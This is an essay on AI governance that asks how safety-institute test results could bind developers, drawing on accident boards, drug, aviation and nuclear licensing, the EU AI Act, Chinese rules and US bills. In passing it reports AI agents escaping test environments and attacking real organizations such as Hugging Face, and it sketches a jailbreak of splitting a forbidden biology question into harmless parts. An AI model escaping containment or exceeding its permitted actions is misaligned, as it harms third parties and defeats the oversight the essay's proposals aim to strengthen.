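Aircraft and chemical plants stay in use for decades, so advice that arrives a year after an accident can still prevent the next one. But a frontier model may have a successor within weeks. *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (Artificial Analysis, November 2026) described Google's fourth model in seven weeks, or about one every 12 days. Companies may not keep up that pace for long, but the table below shows how the boards' timetables would compare if one did.

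| Step | Time | Models released meanwhile at Google's pace |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent NTSB recommendations after the Washington collision | 37 days | About 3 |
| Transportation Secretary's deadline to answer | 90 days | About 7 |
| EPA and Labor deadline to answer | 180 days | About 15 |
| CSB investigations finished in fiscal 2025 | 365 to 465 days | About 30 to 38 |

Train control took 50 years from the first recommendation to the last installation, and the oldest AI institutes have existed for three years. If an institute waited 90 days for an answer about one model's safeguards, the developer might already have replaced the model. A recommendation about how a company works, such as isolating agents during hacking tests, would stay useful for longer because it would apply to each new model the company tests. The NTSB and CSB make many such recommendations, about training, inspections and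 procedures.

### What could an institute copy?

An institute could copy several of these features without the power to block a model. The easiest is a public register of recommendations, showing whether the developer has accepted, refused or not answered each one. An institute could start one now, if its government allowed it, and leave out the details of unfixed flaws. It should also report its success rate as a share of all recommendations issued, and list the refused ones separately so that the rate doesn't hide them.

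A duty to respond would give AI safety institutes more influence over developers. OpenAI has not publicly described any change in response to UK AISI's finding about GPT-6 Astra's unsanctioned attacks in simulations. Under a rule like the NTSB's, OpenAI would have to accept the finding in full, accept part of it, or refuse it, giving a timetable for any changes and reasons for any refusal. It could still refuse and keep selling the model, but customers and legislators would see its reasons. If it promised a repair, the institute could test the repair after the deadline.

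Such a rule would need a much shorter deadline, perhaps ten days for a serious finding, and some consequence for missing it. The Chemical Safety Board marks a response as unacceptable if none arrives within 270 days, according to *What are CSB recommendations?*. An AI register could apply the same mark the day after its own deadline. Developers could agree to these terms in a new memorandum, although a company that disliked the publicity could withdraw. A statute would require companies to answer while leaving them free to reject the advice.

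An AI accident investigator would need a statute to compel evidence. When METR investigated the attack on Hugging Face, its agreement with OpenAI excluded the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems. An investigator with the powers of the US Chemical Safety Board (CSB) could have demanded records of that compromise and questioned staff under oath. But the CSB's right of entry begins only after an accident has done serious harm, so copying it word for word would be a mistake. For AI, the trigger could be an agent's escape from a test environment, whether or not anyone was hurt.

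The investigator would also have to hear about the escape. Congress told the Chemical Safety Board (CSB) in 1990 to require companies to report accidents but set no deadline, and the board issued the rule only in 2020 (CSB, *Accidental Release Reporting*, 2020). Companies reported more than 555 serious incidents in the following five and a half years. A law on AI incidents should therefore set a deadline for the reporting rule.

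Legislators could also copy the rule that protects the CSB from needing approval before it publishes its reports. A similar clause in CAISI's statute would have given it legal grounds to object when officials told it to pause publication.

The last choice is who must respond to an institute's findings. The two boards' statutes require officials to respond, because those officials can bind companies. Britain and the United States could require a named minister or cabinet secretary to respond to the most serious findings within days and say whether the government will act. If such a duty had covered UK AISI's result on Fable 5 in June 2026, someone in government would have had to assess it and give reasons for acting or not acting.

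## What would a law need for test results to bind?

Test results bind only if a law specifies which models developers must submit, which results are unacceptable, and what a developer may not do after an unacceptable result. If the law only required developers to respond to findings, a developer could still reject a finding and release the model.

The two most detailed proposals are *Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024), which adapts the American system for certifying aircraft, and the "Advanced AI Framework" (Anthropic, 2026), published in June. The table below draws on both. "Agency" means whichever public body has the power to decide, whether or not it also runs the tests.

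| Part of the law | Main options | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Computing power used in training; company size; measured capabilities | Developers cannot tell whether the law applies to them |
| Duty to submit | Before training, internal use or release | A developer submits late or never |
| Access | Safeguards on and off; internals; records; staff | A model passes because testers saw too little |
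| Standard | Fixed limits for all models; requirements set for each model | Officials stop a model for reasons nobody could have foreseen |
| Deadline | A fixed number of days, with or without extensions | The review outlasts the model's commercial life |
| Agency silence | Release allowed; release barred; one short extension | The agency blocks a model by doing nothing |
| Remedies | More tests; a required fix; limited release; fines; a hold order | Officials must choose between a warning and a shutdown |
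| Retesting | Every test again; the failed test plus a sample | A repair or update creates a new flaw |
| Appeal | Fast court review; or the agency must ask a court for the order | A mistaken or political order stands |
| Secrecy | Duties on testers; limited redactions | Trade secrets leak, or findings disappear |
| Liability | Approval gives no immunity; approval gives some protection | A developer stops looking for flaws once it has passed |
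| Funding | Fees; a pooled industry fund; a multi-year budget | A government starves the agency without repealing the law |

### Choosing among the options

It is hard to decide which models a law should cover because the law has to identify dangerous models before anyone has tested them. Governments often learn what a model can do only after it has been trained, but a developer knows in advance roughly how much computing power the training will use. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* therefore uses computing power as a proxy for danger, and describes 10²⁶ arithmetic operations as the usual threshold for extra scrutiny.

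Anthropic proposes a threshold of 10²⁵ operations, but only for developers that also earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, which is above Anthropic's threshold and below the usual one. Any such number goes out of date as developers learn to train capable models with less computing. Anthropic would have the agency review the criteria at least once a year and perhaps replace them with a test of capabilities.

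The standard for an unacceptable result determines how much discretion officials have. Under one of Anthropic's options, the agency could act only in four situations:

- The developer has not completed and published the required reports or independent evaluation.
- The evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest.
- The evaluator had too little time or access.
- The developer's risk assessment or the evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophic harm, even with the safeguards on.

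This would stop a minister from banning a model on a hunch, but it would also stop an agency from acting on a danger that only its own staff had noticed. *Certified Safe* gives officials more discretion. While a model is in training, the regulator would write a list of requirements for it, and the developer would propose an experiment to show that it meets each one. That suits models with unfamiliar abilities, but a developer would learn the full standard only after spending much of the money.

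Drug law shows why a testing law should say what happens if the agency doesn't decide by its deadline. In 1938 Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) 60 days to block an unsafe medicine, and in 1962 it extended this to 180 days, according to *Certified Safe*. If products are approved automatically when the deadline passes, an overworked agency will let some dangerous ones through, but automatic refusal would let officials block a product without giving a reason that a court could examine. Automatic approval is the more reasonable default for a hosted model, which runs on the developer's servers, because the agency can still order the model's withdrawal.

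The strongest remedy is a *hold order*, which legally bars a developer from releasing a model, or requires the developer to withdraw it, until a stated condition is met. Smaller remedies, such as further tests, stronger safeguards or additional training, should come first where they would work. For an imminent catastrophe, Anthropic suggests a provisional order that would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it.

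Anthropic would bar evaluators from revealing confidential information but let them publish anything else, including how a developer behaved during the review. Evaluators would have more freedom than under Anthropic's own contract with METR, which gave the company a veto. Anthropic also proposes that complying with the rules should not protect developers from lawsuits under state law. That seems right, because no test catches everything, and a developer that could not be sued over a missed flaw would have less reason to look for it.

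Fees from developers would protect the agency's budget from some of the political pressure that CAISI has faced. But when only a few companies pay, each has some leverage over the agency, so a law should set the fees in advance and pool them.

### Internal deployment

A rule that applies only at release does not cover a model that the developer uses internally. *Why we should regulate AI before development*, from the European think tank CFG, points out that someone could steal such a model or release it by accident. CFG proposes that governments define some systems as too risky to develop at all, and require safety guarantees before development starts.

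*Certified Safe* proposes requiring developers to get the regulator's permission before any training run above a computing threshold, and requiring tests during training. It still lists unsanctioned internal deployment among the five main obstacles to the plan, since a developer could quietly start using a model before the final approval.

Anthropic would rely on reporting instead. Developers would publish a risk report at least every six months, covering any internal model that is substantially riskier than the ones they offer outside the company. They would also report critical safety incidents to the agency within 15 days of discovering them. A company could therefore use a new model internally for almost six months before a risk report on it was due, which is a long time when some developers release new models every few weeks.

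As a middle course, a law could require the developer to notify the agency on the day internal deployment begins and submit a checkpoint within, say, two weeks. Staff could keep using the model under set conditions, such as complete logs and isolation from outside networks, unless the tests found a specified danger. Requiring approval before anyone in the company could use the model would be safer in one respect, but it would keep the developer's own safety researchers from studying it.

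### Open-weight release

A hold order has to come before an open-weight release because nobody can recall published weights. A poisonous medicine is easier to withdraw. *Certified Safe* recounts that in 1937 an American company sold a liquid medicine containing a toxic solvent, which killed more than 100 people, but FDA staff tracked down the 234 gallons that remained.

The tests also have to be harder. According to CFG, removing a model's safety mechanisms by further training can cost as little as $200. An agency should therefore judge an open-weight model by what it can do after hostile retraining. The same model might pass as a hosted service but fail as a download. Granting permission by default when the agency misses its deadline is too risky here. A better rule would allow one short extension if a court agrees.

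Foreign developers are a separate problem because an American or British hold order would not have stopped Moonshot from publishing Kimi K3. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints. A testing law could similarly apply to domestic cloud companies that offer a foreign model, but it would not reach someone who downloads the weights and runs them privately.

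Critics think governments should leave open models alone. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that open models help defensive tools spread, and that firms providing access to models are often best placed to detect and stop abuse. This is a good argument against banning all open-weight models, but a weaker one against testing the few most capable, because a person who runs a model at home has no access provider to stop them.

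### Medicines, aircraft and reactors

Three American regulators already run approval systems with most of these parts: the FDA for medicines, the FAA for aircraft, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) for reactors. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) uses all three as models for AI.

| Stage | Medicines | Aircraft | Reactors | Possible AI version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early permission | Before trials on people | Agreed requirements and test plan | Construction permit | Before training or internal deployment |
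| Evidence | Laboratory studies and clinical trials | Ground and flight tests | A structured safety case | Capability tests and attacks on safeguards |
| Final permission | Approval to sell | Certificates for the design and for production | Operating license | Permission to release |
| Afterwards | Safety monitoring and recalls | Maintenance instructions and grounding | Inspections and shutdown | Monitoring, incident reports and withdrawal |

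The FAA's way of checking evidence would transfer well to AI. A manufacturer carries out most of the tests, while the FAA observes some, repeats a sample and has its own pilots fly the aircraft. *Certified Safe* would give an AI regulator full access to the model so it could do the same, and suggests that the regulator not tell the developer which experiments it will repeat. An agency with a few dozen testers could supervise far more work this way than it could do itself. The FAA's separate production certificate would be less useful for AI, because copies of a model are identical unless someone changes them.

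The comparison fails because AI testing lacks an agreed measure of safety, which medicine and aviation have. A clinical trial counts deaths and illnesses in patients who took the drug and in similar patients who did not, so the FDA can approve a drug with known side effects if it does more good than harm. In aviation, *Certified Safe* counted two deaths in American commercial flying between 2010 and 2024, at more than ten million flights a year. A collision near Washington in January 2025 killed many times that number. Engineers may disagree about how safe the system is in light of that collision, but they agree on counting deaths.

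AI has no agreed measure of this kind. No accepted method exists for converting UK AISI's Zero Energy results into expected damage to real companies, let alone for weighing that damage against the models' benefits. The harm also depends on how well others defend themselves, and the worst outcomes have never happened. *Certified Safe* accordingly treats writing a specific and complete list of requirements as one of the hardest parts of its proposal.

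A law could partly avoid the difficulty by defining failure in terms of what testers can observe. For example, it could make a release unlawful if people without training in biology can defeat the safeguards within ten hours and get help with a listed pathogen. The ten-hour limit would be somewhat arbitrary, but developers could prepare for the test, a court could check whether the agency had applied it, and the agency could change the limit as evidence came in.

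### One model's 40 days

Suppose such a law gives the agency 30 days to decide. A developer called Larkfield wants to sell Heron, a hosted model, as soon as the 30 days end.

On day 1 Larkfield submits Heron with its safeguards on and off, its own test results, and a signed statement that this is the version it will sell. On day 2 the agency confirms that the file is complete, which sets the deadline 30 days later, on day 32. Heron passes the hacking tests. On day 11 a tester discovers that splitting a forbidden biology question into harmless-looking parts defeats the safeguards.

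The agency tells Larkfield about the weakness the next day, so the company can start repairing it. Meanwhile, a second team, which has not seen the first team's prompts, investigates the weakness with its own volunteers. On day 19 it confirms that untrained people can get past the safeguards in about four hours. Larkfield argues at a hearing on day 21 that textbooks contain most of the same information. The agency replies that Heron also corrected the volunteers' mistakes, which a textbook cannot do. On day 23 it issues a hold order with written reasons. Until the safeguards meet the ten-hour standard, Larkfield may not offer Heron to the public, but it may supply the model to vetted software companies.

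Larkfield appeals on day 24 and keeps working on the safeguards. On day 31 it submits a new classifier and leaves the model unchanged. The agency has ten days to repeat the failed test, try variations on it and rerun a sample of the others, in case the new classifier has weakened a different safeguard. A judge hears the appeal in closed session on day 36. She finds that the agency applied the published standard, and she refuses to lift the hold but orders the agency to give Larkfield the second team's full results. The repaired safeguards pass on day 39, the hold ends, and Heron goes on sale on day 40, a week later than Larkfield planned.

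Retraining Heron would have taken longer, because retraining can change behavior unrelated to the flaw and the agency would have had to repeat many more tests. *Certified Safe* predicts that, for this reason, developers will often prefer to change the conditions of release. If the agency had reached day 32 without a decision, Larkfield could have lawfully launched the flawed model. The agency would then have needed a hold order to withdraw it, and some users might already have found the trick.

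### How many holds would be mistakes?

The second team in the example is close to essential because, when unacceptable models are rare, even a fairly accurate test can stop more acceptable models than unacceptable ones. If 5 in every 100 models are unacceptable, a test that catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 10% of the acceptable ones would stop 4.5 unacceptable models (5 × 0.9) and 9.5 acceptable ones (95 × 0.1). About two in three of the 14 holds would be mistaken.

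If the agency gives a second test to the 14 flagged models and holds only those that fail again, the result depends on whether the second test repeats the first one's errors. The table assumes that the second test also catches 90% of the unacceptable models it is run on.

| Out of 100 models | One test | Second test makes independent errors | Second test repeats half the false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
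| Unacceptable models stopped | 4.5 | 4.05 | 4.05 |
| Unacceptable models released | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Acceptable models stopped | 9.5 | 0.95 | 4.75 |
| Share of holds that are mistaken | 68% | 19% | 54% |

An independent second test prevents 8.55 mistaken holds, nine-tenths of the total, but lets through 0.45 more unacceptable models, nearly doubling the number released. That is 19 mistaken holds prevented for each extra unacceptable model released. The tradeoff is probably worthwhile for a model that leaks some private data, but may not be for one that helps people make a pathogen.

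The agency can stop more bad models and fewer good ones by spending more on the second test, since only 14 models in 100 need it. If that test caught 98% of the unacceptable models and wrongly flagged 2% of the others, the two stages together would stop 4.41 bad models and only 0.19 good ones per 100. The last column shows why the agency shouldn't try to save money by running the same questions twice.

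The share of holds that are mistaken also depends on how common unacceptable models are. With the single test, it is about 92% if 1 model in 100 is unacceptable, and about 21% if 30 in 100 are. An agency that mainly tests models from careful developers will therefore produce mostly false alarms, even with a good test. All of these rates are invented. The real ones would be hard to measure, because nobody can count the dangerous models a test missed until some cause harm.

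An adviser can tolerate more false alarms than an agency with binding powers. When an institute warns a developer by mistake, the developer checks the finding, rejects it and loses a few days. The developer in effect runs a second test, although it has an interest in the result. It can't reject a hold order, so the law has to provide another check. If each mistaken hold lasted three weeks and cost a developer $20 million a week, mistaken holds would waste $570 million per 100 models with the single test, compared with $57 million with two independent tests.

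Wrong passes matter more too. Customers may read permission to release as a government guarantee and take fewer precautions of their own.

### Free speech

In the United States, a developer would probably challenge a hold order on free-speech grounds under the First Amendment. Courts would first have to decide whether a model is speech. Mark and Scher think the amendment probably protects the algorithms that engineers write and discuss, and text that people produce with a model, but not the weights. Rozenshtein (2024) likewise argues in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* that weights mainly serve as instructions to a machine, whereas people use source code to express ideas to one another. The legal scholar Peter Salib says that speech is protected only if it has a protected speaker, so a model's outputs get at most the weaker protection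 the law gives to tools for speaking and listening.

On the other side, in *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence*, Barthold (2026) relies on the public's right to receive information whatever its source. He adds that developers make protected editorial choices when they select training data and design guardrails. An essay in Lawfare calls language models a form of "pure speech", which would mean strict scrutiny, requiring the government to show a compelling interest and a narrowly tailored rule.

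Legislators can draft a law without first settling whether model weights are speech. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing regime despite that uncertainty. According to Mark and Scher, courts expect four safeguards when officials license speech: clear standards, prompt decisions, access to a court, and a burden on the government to justify a refusal. The fourth conflicts with the medicine model, in which the company must prove that its product is safe. A law that copied the FDA too closely would be weakest on this fourth safeguard, as would a rule that treated the agency's silence as a refusal.

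A test for dangerous biology advice might also count as a restriction on content and so face strict scrutiny. Supporters can cite *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving designated terrorist groups even training in peaceful conflict resolution, without requiring proof that the groups were about to attack. Opponents can reply that safety training sometimes changes what a model says on unrelated subjects, so a narrow rule could restrict a lot of lawful speech. Rules on open-weight models may be the most exposed to legal challenge. *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) concludes that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating them.

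### Due process

The government must also use fair procedures before it takes away something valuable. To decide what procedures are fair, courts weigh the private interest at stake, the risk of error, the value of further safeguards, and the government's interest. In *Bell v. Burson* (1971), the Supreme Court held that Georgia could not suspend an uninsured driver's license after an accident without first holding a hearing on whether the driver might be liable. Mark and Scher infer that a developer might be entitled to a hearing before losing its license for a model.

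The Court has long made an exception for emergencies, allowing officials to seize diseased food first and hear the owner afterwards. A government would argue that a model about to help terrorists is a stronger case for acting first. A developer could answer that food inspectors know what diseased meat looks like, but that a testing agency whose holds are mostly mistaken should have to hear the developer first, because hearings are meant to prevent such mistakes. A hearing months later would do little good if newer models had already replaced the one on hold. The two-stage test and the short appeal in Heron's case would therefore help the law survive in court as well as reduce errors.

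Mark and Scher suggest that licenses should expire unless renewed, so that a developer never acquires a permanent entitlement. They leave open whether the government would have to compensate a developer for a model it could not sell.

### Delegation

No American agency now has general power over the release of AI models, and courts have become less willing to find such powers in old statutes. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court required clear authorization from Congress for rules of major economic or political significance. In *Loper Bright* (2024), it told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of the law. A testing law would therefore have to state plainly that the agency may stop a release. Congress must also give the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, so the law could not just tell the agency to keep AI safe as it sees fit.

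A precise statute would be easier to defend but would go out of date sooner. Leaving the details to agency rules takes time. White House review of a major rule can take 90 days before publication, public comments take at least 30, and a second review can take another 90. If the agency wants companies to fill in a new standard form, the approval steps that Mark and Scher list add up to 268 days.

They want Congress to exempt AI rules from most of this. Their opponents also have a point, since public comment is one of the few chances small developers and outside scientists have to correct a bad standard. Heath (2026), in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, criticizes the June order for seeking to bypass ordinary rulemaking and accountability. Congress could instead let the agency change a test immediately and require it to take comments within the next 60 days.

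### Would approval entrench the largest developers?

Approval rules can protect established companies from competition. David Sacks has accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as quoted in Out of Control's *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?*. Regulatory capture means that companies shape the rules to suit themselves. When Anthropic published its framework, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted more such accusations. *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (Masnick, 2026) reported that most of the AI industry signed an open letter in July defending open-weight models, and that Anthropic was the one leading developer that did not sign.

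Size thresholds answer part of the objection. A start-up with $50 million in revenue and a modest research budget would fall outside Anthropic's proposal. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* also predicts that compliance would cost a small fraction of what frontier training does. But the burden would still be uneven among the companies the law covers. If compliance cost $20 million a year, a developer with $500 million in revenue would spend 4% of it on compliance, while one with $50 billion would spend 0.04%. Some developers might stay just below the threshold to avoid the cost.

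Large developers could also gain by writing the standard. Mark and Scher suggest modeling a law's tests on industry documents, such as OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety frameworks, to help the law survive in court. That would be quick, and the documents are detailed, but it would make two companies' practices the legal requirement for their competitors. An agency that writes its own tests and publishes its reasons would be slower but fairer. The agency should also charge fees in proportion to revenue.

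Out of Control opposes FDA-style licensing but calls for Congress to pass a law with clear standards and transparent procedures, arguing that the unexplained order against Anthropic is worse. An unpredictable regime also favors large companies, because only their chief executives can get a cabinet secretary on the phone.

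## Which laws and bills already give testing some force?

Laws in force in the European Union and China let officials keep a model from the public. The EU can test models for dangerous abilities but does not require approval before release. China controls public release, but it mainly tests whether a chatbot produces forbidden content. California and New York require developers to disclose their own tests but do not require a model to pass any. Four proposals in the US Congress would go further, but none had become law by early December 2026. The British government has not yet introduced the bill it promised in 2024.

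### What the European Commission can do

The EU's AI Act covers companies that place general-purpose models on the European market, wherever the companies are based, according to European Commission guidance. The Act sets stricter duties for models with "systemic risk", and presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has it. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting that threshold, or of learning that it will. It must also evaluate the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Once it has done its own assessment, it can launch without submitting the model or waiting for permission.

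The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these rules since August 2, 2026. Under *Article 92*, it may evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, or to judge compliance when the developer's documents are not enough. It can test the model itself or appoint independent experts. If the evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern, *Article 93* lets the Commission ask the developer to add safeguards. The Commission may also ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

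Under the article, these steps are requests, but a developer that refuses one risks a fine. *Article 101* sets the maximum at 3% of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with €20 billion in turnover could owe up to €600 million. The result of an EU evaluation can therefore be binding, unlike any institute's finding.

The Commission can also fine a developer for keeping its testers out. "Blocking a model evaluation is finable on its own," the lawyer Elisabetta Righini told The Next Web. The same outlet reported that the EU had sought access to Anthropic's Mythos for months before the company agreed in June. A Commission spokesperson had already warned that the Commission would "ensure" it got access, if needed, once its powers began, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. The approaching start of those powers may have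 helped secure access, although nobody has shown that it influenced Anthropic's decision.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the European Commission ask a developer for source code, model weights, access to the computers that host the model, and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also require the developer to switch off any logging that would track what the testers do. When it appoints outside experts, it must consider whether they have had contracts with the developer in at least the previous 12 months. No published agreement gives UK AISI or the American center anything comparable.

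The ordinary procedure is slow. The Commission has to request access, run the evaluation and send the developer its preliminary findings, and the developer then gets at least 21 days to reply before any fine. In urgent cases, the same regulation lets the Commission order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings.

Interim measures are the closest thing in EU law to a hold order, and the Commission could in principle impose them before a launch. But they require a prima facie finding that the developer has infringed the Act, as well as a risk of serious damage. An alarming test result might not be enough if the developer had assessed and reduced the risk as the Act requires. A developer could also argue in court that the Commission has given itself a power that the Act does not contain, since Articles 92, 93 and 101 do not mention interim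 measures.

### Does the Act cover a test that went wrong?

The first major case may depend on whether the Act covers what happens inside a laboratory. On December 4, Bloomberg reported, in a story relayed by Reuters, that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had escaped from test environments and hacked other organizations. Proceedings could open in December or slip to January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

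Those requests went out by mid-October. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient, according to Euronews, as cited by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said the AI Office was asking about security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. The security questions include whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

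The companies' best defense is probably Article 2(8) of the Act, which exempts research, testing and development on a model before it reaches the market. Lawyers told reporters in October that this exemption covers both incidents because they happened during tests. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still show a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

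The exemption seems strongest for OpenAI's unreleased model, which carried out most of the attack on Hugging Face. It is weaker for GPT-5.6, which also took part, because OpenAI had begun releasing it in June. The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a deliberate trial outside a laboratory. The agents reached real companies, but that definition does not fit an escape well. OpenAI could also point out that the attack took place in July, before the Commission had the power to fine anyone.

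If the exemption protects both companies, the EU will have strong powers over models on sale but very few over internal deployment. If it does not, the AI Office could examine internal deployment, which institutes hardly see. Political pressure could limit the EU's powers in either case. President Trump threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs after it fined Google $1 billion under a different law in July, according to The Next Web.

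### China's check before public release

China has required a check before release since August 15, 2023. Article 17 of its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services covers services that can shape public opinion or mobilize people, which in practice includes public chatbots. Providers must complete a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The provider tests the service itself or hires a testing firm, then submits the results to the regulator's provincial office, where officials can try the service before the file goes to the national office. A provider that skips the process risks an order to suspend the service.

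Unlike the EU, China has published pass marks. Its national standard GB/T 45654-2025 lists 31 risks in five groups:

- content that violates "core socialist values", including calls to subvert the state;
- discrimination;
- commercial violations, such as stealing trade secrets;
- infringement of people's rights, such as privacy;
- answers too unreliable for sensitive uses such as medicine.

The provider draws at least 1,000 questions from a test bank, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should not answer, and no more than 5% of a set it should answer. The 5% limit stops a provider from passing with a chatbot that refuses everything.

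Hundreds of services have completed the process, which shows that a government can run checks before release without halting a large industry. A model could give unacceptable answers to 100 of the 1,000 questions and still pass. A censor can tolerate that, but the pass marks would be far too loose for the dangers that institutes study, such as a model helping people make a pathogen. The standard also has no equivalent of UK AISI's cyber ranges.

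The rule applies to services offered to the public in mainland China, so it does not cover models that developers use only internally. It also does not directly regulate publishing weights for users abroad. A foreign government would therefore learn little from a Moonshot filing about whether Kimi K3 was safe to download.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and report their risk assessments and any use of outside evaluators when they release a new model. They must also send the state summaries of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The maximum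 penalty is $1 million per violation.

California's SB 53 gives no state agency the right to test a model or delay its release. It does require developers to follow their published frameworks, which can give a test result some indirect force. If a company commits in its framework not to release a model that can design a bioweapon, and releases one anyway, the state's attorney general could sue. But the company can weaken the framework if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days.

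New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on January 1, 2027. It shortens the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours and creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version the legislature first passed would also have barred developers from releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Hochul negotiated amendments that removed this ban, so the final law, like California's, requires disclosure but doesn't require models to pass a test. Illinois also has a frontier safety law, according to a document from Representative Lori Trahan's office described in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

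### The Hawley-Blumenthal bill

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) in September 2025. The bill comes closest of any proposal to mandatory government testing. The Energy Department would run a program to test advanced models for dangers such as loss of control. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over code, training data and model weights. A developer that deployed a model without complying would owe at least $1 million a day.

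This would fix the access problem, but the bill sets no standard that a model must meet, so a developer that cooperated fully could still release a model that did terribly in the tests. The department would use what it learned to propose a permanent system of oversight to Congress. Hawley told Roll Call, in *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026), that the administration already did some of this testing informally and that he wanted to "put a little more process around it".

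### The FRONTIER Act and the draft before it

In June 2026, US Representatives Jay Obernolte and Trahan put out a 269-page discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. It would have required developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish safety frameworks, with penalties of up to $1 million a day, and overridden state laws on AI development for three years. In July they introduced a narrower bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925), which goes further on testing.

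The bill's strictest duties would apply to developers that, over the previous 36 months, have earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. Each would have to hire an independent verification organization, a private assessor licensed by the Commerce Department. The assessor could see unredacted records, question staff and examine systems, and its work would cover internal deployment. At least every six months, it would report on whether the developer had reduced catastrophic risk enough that the model's expected benefits outweighed it. The bill counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

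When the assessor recommends a correction, the developer has 14 days to describe what it will do. The assessor then has seven days to give its opinion of that plan, and the Commerce Department receives both by day 30. The developer could be fined for missing a deadline but not for rejecting the advice. The assessor resembles the NTSB in this respect, but it has much better access and gets its answer sooner.

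A finding of imminent catastrophic risk is different, because the assessor must refer it to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary could then restrict the model's development, internal use or release:

- A provisional order would last up to 45 days. The developer could ask for a hearing within ten days, and the Secretary would have to decide the case within 30 days of the request.
- A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only after making a new finding.
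- Violations would cost up to $10 million a day, and a willful violation could bring ten years in prison.

These orders could block a model even before its release, and they would also cover new models trained substantially on the restricted model's outputs. Their weak point is court review, because a developer could bring a constitutional challenge at once, but no court could hear an ordinary appeal until the Secretary issued a final order. A mistaken provisional order could therefore last 45 days, more than twice as long as the June shutdown of Fable 5.

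The bill would make that shutdown harder to repeat in other ways. The Secretary would have to state the danger and the conditions for lifting the order, and no other federal official could restrict a model mainly because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could still restrict a model for other reasons, such as keeping technology from China, which apparently also worried them in June. Amazon's narrow bypass would probably not have met the bill's standard.

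The FRONTIER Act does not mention the American testing center. If the Commerce Secretary has published test methods relevant to a danger, the department must apply them before a final order, but the bill doesn't say who would run the tests. The bill would also stop states from enforcing their own new duties on disclosure, audits and incident reports. The text that Trahan's office posted sets no end date for that ban, although Roll Call still described a three-year limit in September. Supporters of state laws would therefore give up SB 53 and the RAISE Act in exchange for stronger federal powers.

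### The AI Kill Switch Act

The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down in an emergency. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order developers to do so after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, according to Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). The cybersecurity agency CISA would decide which companies, models and incidents the law covered.

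A bipartisan bill would set maximum penalties of $2 million a day for lacking a kill switch and $20 million a day for disobeying a shutdown order, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). A shutdown order could have helped in July if someone had noticed OpenAI's agents while they were still attacking Hugging Face. But the bill mainly requires companies to be able to stop a model, not to test it, and a kill switch would not work on published open-weight models.

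### Will any of the bills pass?

None of these bills had enough support to pass in mid-September. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no action on the FRONTIER Act after July 23, when the House referred it to two committees. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that Hawley and Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their bill. But House Speaker Mike Johnson said companies could regulate themselves, and Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. This Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and the sponsors of any bill it has not passed by then will have to start again in the next one.

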